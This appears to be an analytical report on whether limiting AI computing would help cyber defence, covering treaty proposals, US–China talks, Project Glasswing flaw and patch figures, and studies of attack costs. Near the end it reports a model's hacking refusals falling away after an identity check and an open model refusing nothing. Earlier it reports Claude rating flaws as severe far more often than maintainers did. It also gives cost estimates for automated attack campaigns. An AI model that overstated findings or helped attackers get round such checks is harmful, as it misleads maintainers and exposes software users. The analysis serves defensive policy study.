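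Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could also stop renting them computing power or selling them access to AI models. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. MIRI defends this as protection against extinction. Governments seem unlikely to take the same risk to prevent a better hacking model.

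Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would oversee both the training and the running of AI models. Chips would report their computing use directly to the agency, which would agree on limits with member countries and could lower them as algorithms improved. Unlike MIRI's limits, these would cover inference, but they depend on secure counters that nobody has built yet. The agency would also have trouble telling an attack from ordinary use by the amount of computing alone.

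### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In the US–China talks of autumn 2026, the two countries discussed how to warn each other of AI accidents, not how to limit computing. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for reporting serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Both countries agreed to keep talking about AI safety, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as a major obstacle.

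Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree on the alert system, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the US lead.

Bessent said he expected that before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A day before the summit opened, it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the summit, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave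 no details.

Neither country can verify much under these arrangements. An alert channel works only if a government chooses to report its own accident, and sharing test methods doesn't let either government test the other's models. Neither government has announced a plan to declare clusters, admit inspectors or limit training. The channel could still be useful if an AI-driven attack got out of control and one government needed to tell the other that it hadn't ordered the attack.

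### The price of strict control

MIRI concedes that there is no political will for its treaty, and suggests starting with transparency measures and adding stricter rules later. Even if governments came to support it, the plan would have serious drawbacks.

Inspectors would see training code and data that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. The draft would let them review the data on site but not take it away, and would allow more automated checks at military facilities. These precautions would help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, because someone has to learn enough about a computation to be sure it is allowed.

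Strict control would also give a few governments great power over everyone else's computing. They could favour established companies, shut out academic researchers or spy on critics. MIRI admits that its plan could help authoritarian governments, but thinks the alternative is worse, because a single company or government that built and controlled a superintelligence could become impossible to challenge. This argument assumes that superintelligence is close, so someone who mainly worries about hacking has much less reason to accept these risks.

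MIRI's proposed treaty would stop developers from training more capable general models, which might have helped with medicine, science or security. It would keep existing models in use, allow exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and let chip production continue under monitoring. People would keep many of the benefits they already get from AI, but nobody can say what the models that were never trained would have achieved.

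Some argue that tracking only new chips would be enough, because they quickly outnumber the ones people already own. MIRI disagrees, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. It would search for the old chips and accept that some groups of 16 or fewer would remain unmonitored.

This may be good enough for large training runs, since small hidden groups of chips are slow and hard to combine, but it isn't good enough for attacks. Even if governments found 99% of the million or so unaccounted-for chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, the remaining 10,000 would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. At the speeds assumed earlier, these servers could make more than 300,000 attack runs a month, each using 100 million tokens.

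## Would scarce computing hurt attackers more than defenders?

Defenders use the same models as attackers, so a limit on everyone's computing would also slow the search for flaws to fix. A general shortage would probably hurt defenders more, because they have to check everything they run, while an attacker can choose one weak target. But defenders' biggest problem now is that people can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. By November 2026, open-source projects had released fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

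### Security as a spending race

The often quoted price of $12,500 for a Mythos Preview run comes from an argument about defence in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026). Breunig noted that models in AISI's tests kept getting further through a simulated network as they used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. If that continues, defenders can make a system safe only by using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will use. Breunig compares this to the "proof of work" that secures Bitcoin, where the computers that do the most calculation tend to win and cleverness doesn't help.

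On this view, a limit that halved both sides' computing would change nothing, because only the ratio between them matters. Defenders can improve the ratio by pooling their money. If 1,000 companies rely on the same open-source program and each spends $1,000 on checking it, an attacker has to spend $1 million alone to match them. Breunig concedes that attackers would also gain more from breaking into such a widely used program.

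The argument assumes that both sides can use equally good models, that more searching keeps turning up more flaws, and that a flaw stops being dangerous once defenders find it. Breunig accepts that the second assumption could fail if models reach a point where using more tokens reveals few new flaws.

antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, thinks they will reach it. A program has a limited number of states, and a model has a limited number of useful ideas about them. After enough attempts, the model's intelligence decides what it can find, however many tokens it uses. The example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which a model can recognise only by connecting several separate errors. antirez tried the open model GPT-OSS-120b and found that it flagged suspicious code without understanding how the errors combined. A similar model did better in AISLE's test, but with the relevant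 code and hints.

In AISI's tests, the newest models kept improving beyond 100 million tokens, which supports Breunig's position. Epoch AI's failed attempts on Chrome with GLM-5.3 fit antirez's account. If antirez is right about the hardest flaws, early access to a better model would help defenders more than a larger supply of chips.

### How many flaws are left?

Before AI, people could check only a small part of the world's software. Attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaw, so fixing one seldom deprived an attacker of a flaw they knew about. If AI lets defenders search nearly all important code, they could eventually find almost every flaw an attacker might use, and they could check new code before releasing it. This is the main reason to expect AI to favour defence in the long run.

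A simple model shows why things may get worse first. If the two sides search independently:

usable flaws = total flaws × share attackers find × (1 − share defenders find and fix)

The table applies this to a program with 1,000 flaws, assuming that both sides search equally well.

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|
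| 10% | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 469 |
| 80% | 160 | 720 |
| 95% | 48 | 837 |

If flaws are fixed quickly, attackers gain from better searching at first and then lose, but if fixes are slow, they keep gaining. A limit that reduced both sides from 95% to 80% would more than triple the number of usable flaws in the middle column but slightly reduce it in the last column. So there is a case for slowing everyone down while fixes lag, provided the limit slows attackers, which is doubtful given how little computing they need.

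The model is pessimistic in one respect, because two sides using the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only attackers find. Anthropic's public record of its findings shows signs of such overlap. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between early September and early November. Anthropic updates the record in large batches, so the duplicates may have built up over a longer period.

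Nobody knows how many flaws remain. One rough estimate is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods have found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws there, though later models may find subtler ones. Even if that optimistic estimate is right, 2026 and 2027 are likely to be dangerous, because fixes spread slowly and attackers can study each published fix to learn what flaw it repairs.

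### What extra computing buys each side

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. It tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles, and on 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public exercise in which players use Splunk's software to search a company's activity records and reconstruct two attacks. Each model tried every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

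To measure the value of extra spending, the researchers rescored the finished runs, counting every attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The table compares these scores with the original ones. For the investigations, the score is the share of available points earned.

| Model | Hacking puzzles, $0.80 → full | Investigations, $0.80 → full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
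| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 73.8% → 77.8% |

The paper concludes that extra computing helps attack much more reliably than it helps defence. In an investigation, a model that has missed the important record tends to spend its remaining money on more fruitless searches. Opus 4.8 got the highest score with 603 searches and other tool calls, while DeepSeek V4-Flash made over 4,000 and scored about 20 percentage points lower.

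That conclusion rests mostly on two of the four models. GPT-5.5 gained more on the investigations than on the puzzles. DeepSeek V4-Pro was limited to only $0.75 on the puzzles, so its result there can't show what more money would do. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on the investigations. When the researchers reran DeepSeek V4-Flash with twice the budget per question, its score rose by less than one percentage point. But the rerun cost slightly less in total than the original, so it hardly tests the effect of spending more.

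The models may also owe part of their investigation scores to remembering the exercise, which dates from 2017. Without access to any of the records, Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. For 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers also supplied answers to earlier questions as background, which made the work easier than a fresh investigation.

The labels "attack" and "defence" are slightly misleading here, because a company that searches its own software for flaws needs the skills that Cybench tests. Kassianik and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a shortage of computing would slow the search for flaws on both sides, but slow the investigation of past attacks less. Each attempt costs about $2, so the shortage would have to be extreme to affect either activity much.

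### When skilled labour stops being scarce

The Center for a New American Security expects expensive computing to favour attackers. Its *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that automated security tools used to need little computing, so defenders could run them everywhere. If the best AI models are expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them for all their systems, while attackers can still use them against a few.

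This argument is more convincing for company networks than for shared software. One thorough check of Firefox protects all its users, but each company sets up its network differently and has to pay for its own check.

CNAS also thinks the shortage of skilled people has limited large cyber campaigns. A sophisticated attack can take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to coordinate with a military operation. CNAS gives this as one reason cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive. AI that could carry out an entire attack would remove much of this limit.

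Computing probably wouldn't replace labour as the limit on attackers. On AISI's range, the cheapest complete attack took about 1.5 million tokens for each hour of expert work. At that rate, 3,000 hours of expert work would take 4.5 billion tokens and cost about $3,800 at the average price of Opus in AISI's tests. A real campaign against alert defenders would cost more, and today's models may not be able to complete one. But a state could afford even a hundred times that price.

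### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Most of them found hundreds of serious flaws each in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

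Anthropic also searched open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed in a new version of the software | 629 |

The number reported includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly, without the outside check, so some may be false alarms. Some fixes in the last row may not have reached many users yet.

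VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, calls the results a failure and counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only findings that the public record lists as "fixed", while Anthropic's count of 629 includes every fix that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. Neither total covers flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

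Even Anthropic's higher total is rising slowly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) quoted a figure of 421 from Anthropic in early September, so maintainers released about 208 fixes in eight weeks. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the remaining 4,458 reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are very recent and others describe flaws that maintainers will choose not to fix.

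The slow pace comes largely from a shortage of people. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had too little time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Reports that exaggerate the danger make this worse. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl decided 19 of 34 later reports were not security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity.

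Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberschutz, a small AI scanning project run by Cornelißen's news site, says it has verified and reported 120 flaws, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But such services stay small because each check takes time. More chips would produce more unverified findings unless defenders also used them to test findings and write fixes.

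### What four to seven months are worth

Once a fix exists, users still have to install it. The best current figures are from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as covered in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, though this presumably counts only flaws that organisations did eventually patch. More than 13,000 organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38%.

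Open models trail closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months. The time a defender needs depends mostly on how quickly the software's maker writes a fix. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix. The usual deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days after somebody finds it, so a slow maker might take that long.

| | Fix after 14 days | Fix after 90 days |
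|---|---|---|
| Days until the median installation | 57 | 133 |
| Left over from a four-month delay | 65 days | None (11 days short) |
| Left over from a seven-month delay | 156 days | 80 days |

Defenders also have to find and check the flaw in the remaining days. A seven-month delay is therefore enough for many flaws if defenders get the model on the first day and start immediately. Four months is enough only if the maker is quick. Between four and seven months, each extra month helps considerably because it covers most of the 43 days a typical installation takes.

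No realistic delay would protect everyone. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for Verizon's research. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 35% of cases of flaws on the government list were still open after 28 days, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of repair in the near future. Some industrial equipment can't receive updates at all.

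These figures may already be too optimistic. Verizon's data end in October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), before Mythos Preview multiplied the number of known flaws. Organisations repaired more flaws in 2025 than in any previous year, but their workload grew faster. Abbasi counts 527 million cases linked to the government's list, up from 296 million the year before.

So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck tracked 442 flaws that have an official identifier and are credited to Anthropic, and knew of attacks using two of them. Early access may have let defenders repair the others in time, but many may be of little use to attackers.

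### Limits for all, early access or limits on suspects

Limits on everyone's computing would mainly raise prices. If tokens cost ten times as much, spending 100 million tokens on an attempt to hack each of 1,000 companies would cost $460,000, up from $46,000 at GLM-5.2's prices. The median ransom payment in Verizon's data was almost $140,000, so a criminal gang could cover the higher cost with four such payments. Attackers who own their chips wouldn't pay the higher price. For defenders, Anthropic's promised $100 million of free usage would buy a tenth as much, and volunteers who maintain software have no comparable income to make up the difference.

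A limit on training could keep a more dangerous model from attackers, but if it applied to everyone, it would keep that model from defenders too. Such a limit would improve security only if it slowed the companies that supply defenders less than the companies whose models reach attackers.

Early access gives defenders an advantage without making computing scarcer. It works best for organisations that can repair their own software. Within three weeks of Anthropic launching its scanning product, customers had used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

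The security writer Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust its claims without seeing the details. Anthropic has published more since then, but outsiders still can't check what its partners found in their own products.

The length of the head start also matters. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, supports the 30-day government review in President Trump's June order. Thirty days may be enough to test a model, but the typical organisation takes 43 days to install a fix. CSIS also wants Congress to pay for repairs to open-source software and to systems at small businesses and local utilities, which often lack the money and expertise to use early access.

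Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the company's support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* (Todd) reports that in October the company combined its programmes for defenders into three levels of access. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it also brought in 11 firms to help protect industrial systems and began offering unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. Unchecked findings reach maintainers sooner but leave them with more of the checking.

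Limits on suspected attackers target the right people, and tests by Kassianik and colleagues give some idea of how strong such limits can be. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles and solved only 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed OpenAI's identity check, the model solved 87.2%. This wasn't a controlled experiment. Other things may have changed between the runs, and the model's score on the investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. The refusals blocked little defensive work. Before the check, Sol refused none of the 93 investigation attempts, and the more restrictive Fable 5, which refused every hacking puzzle, refused during only five.

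An attacker whom OpenAI or Anthropic turned away could have used DeepSeek V4-Flash, an open model that refused nothing and solved 86.4% of the puzzles, at $1.45 per solved puzzle. Refusals by closed models therefore offer the most protection against attacks that need a better model, such as those on well-defended software. Refusals also work well alongside early access, because an identity check can block a suspect while admitting a hospital's security team. A general shortage of chips would affect both.
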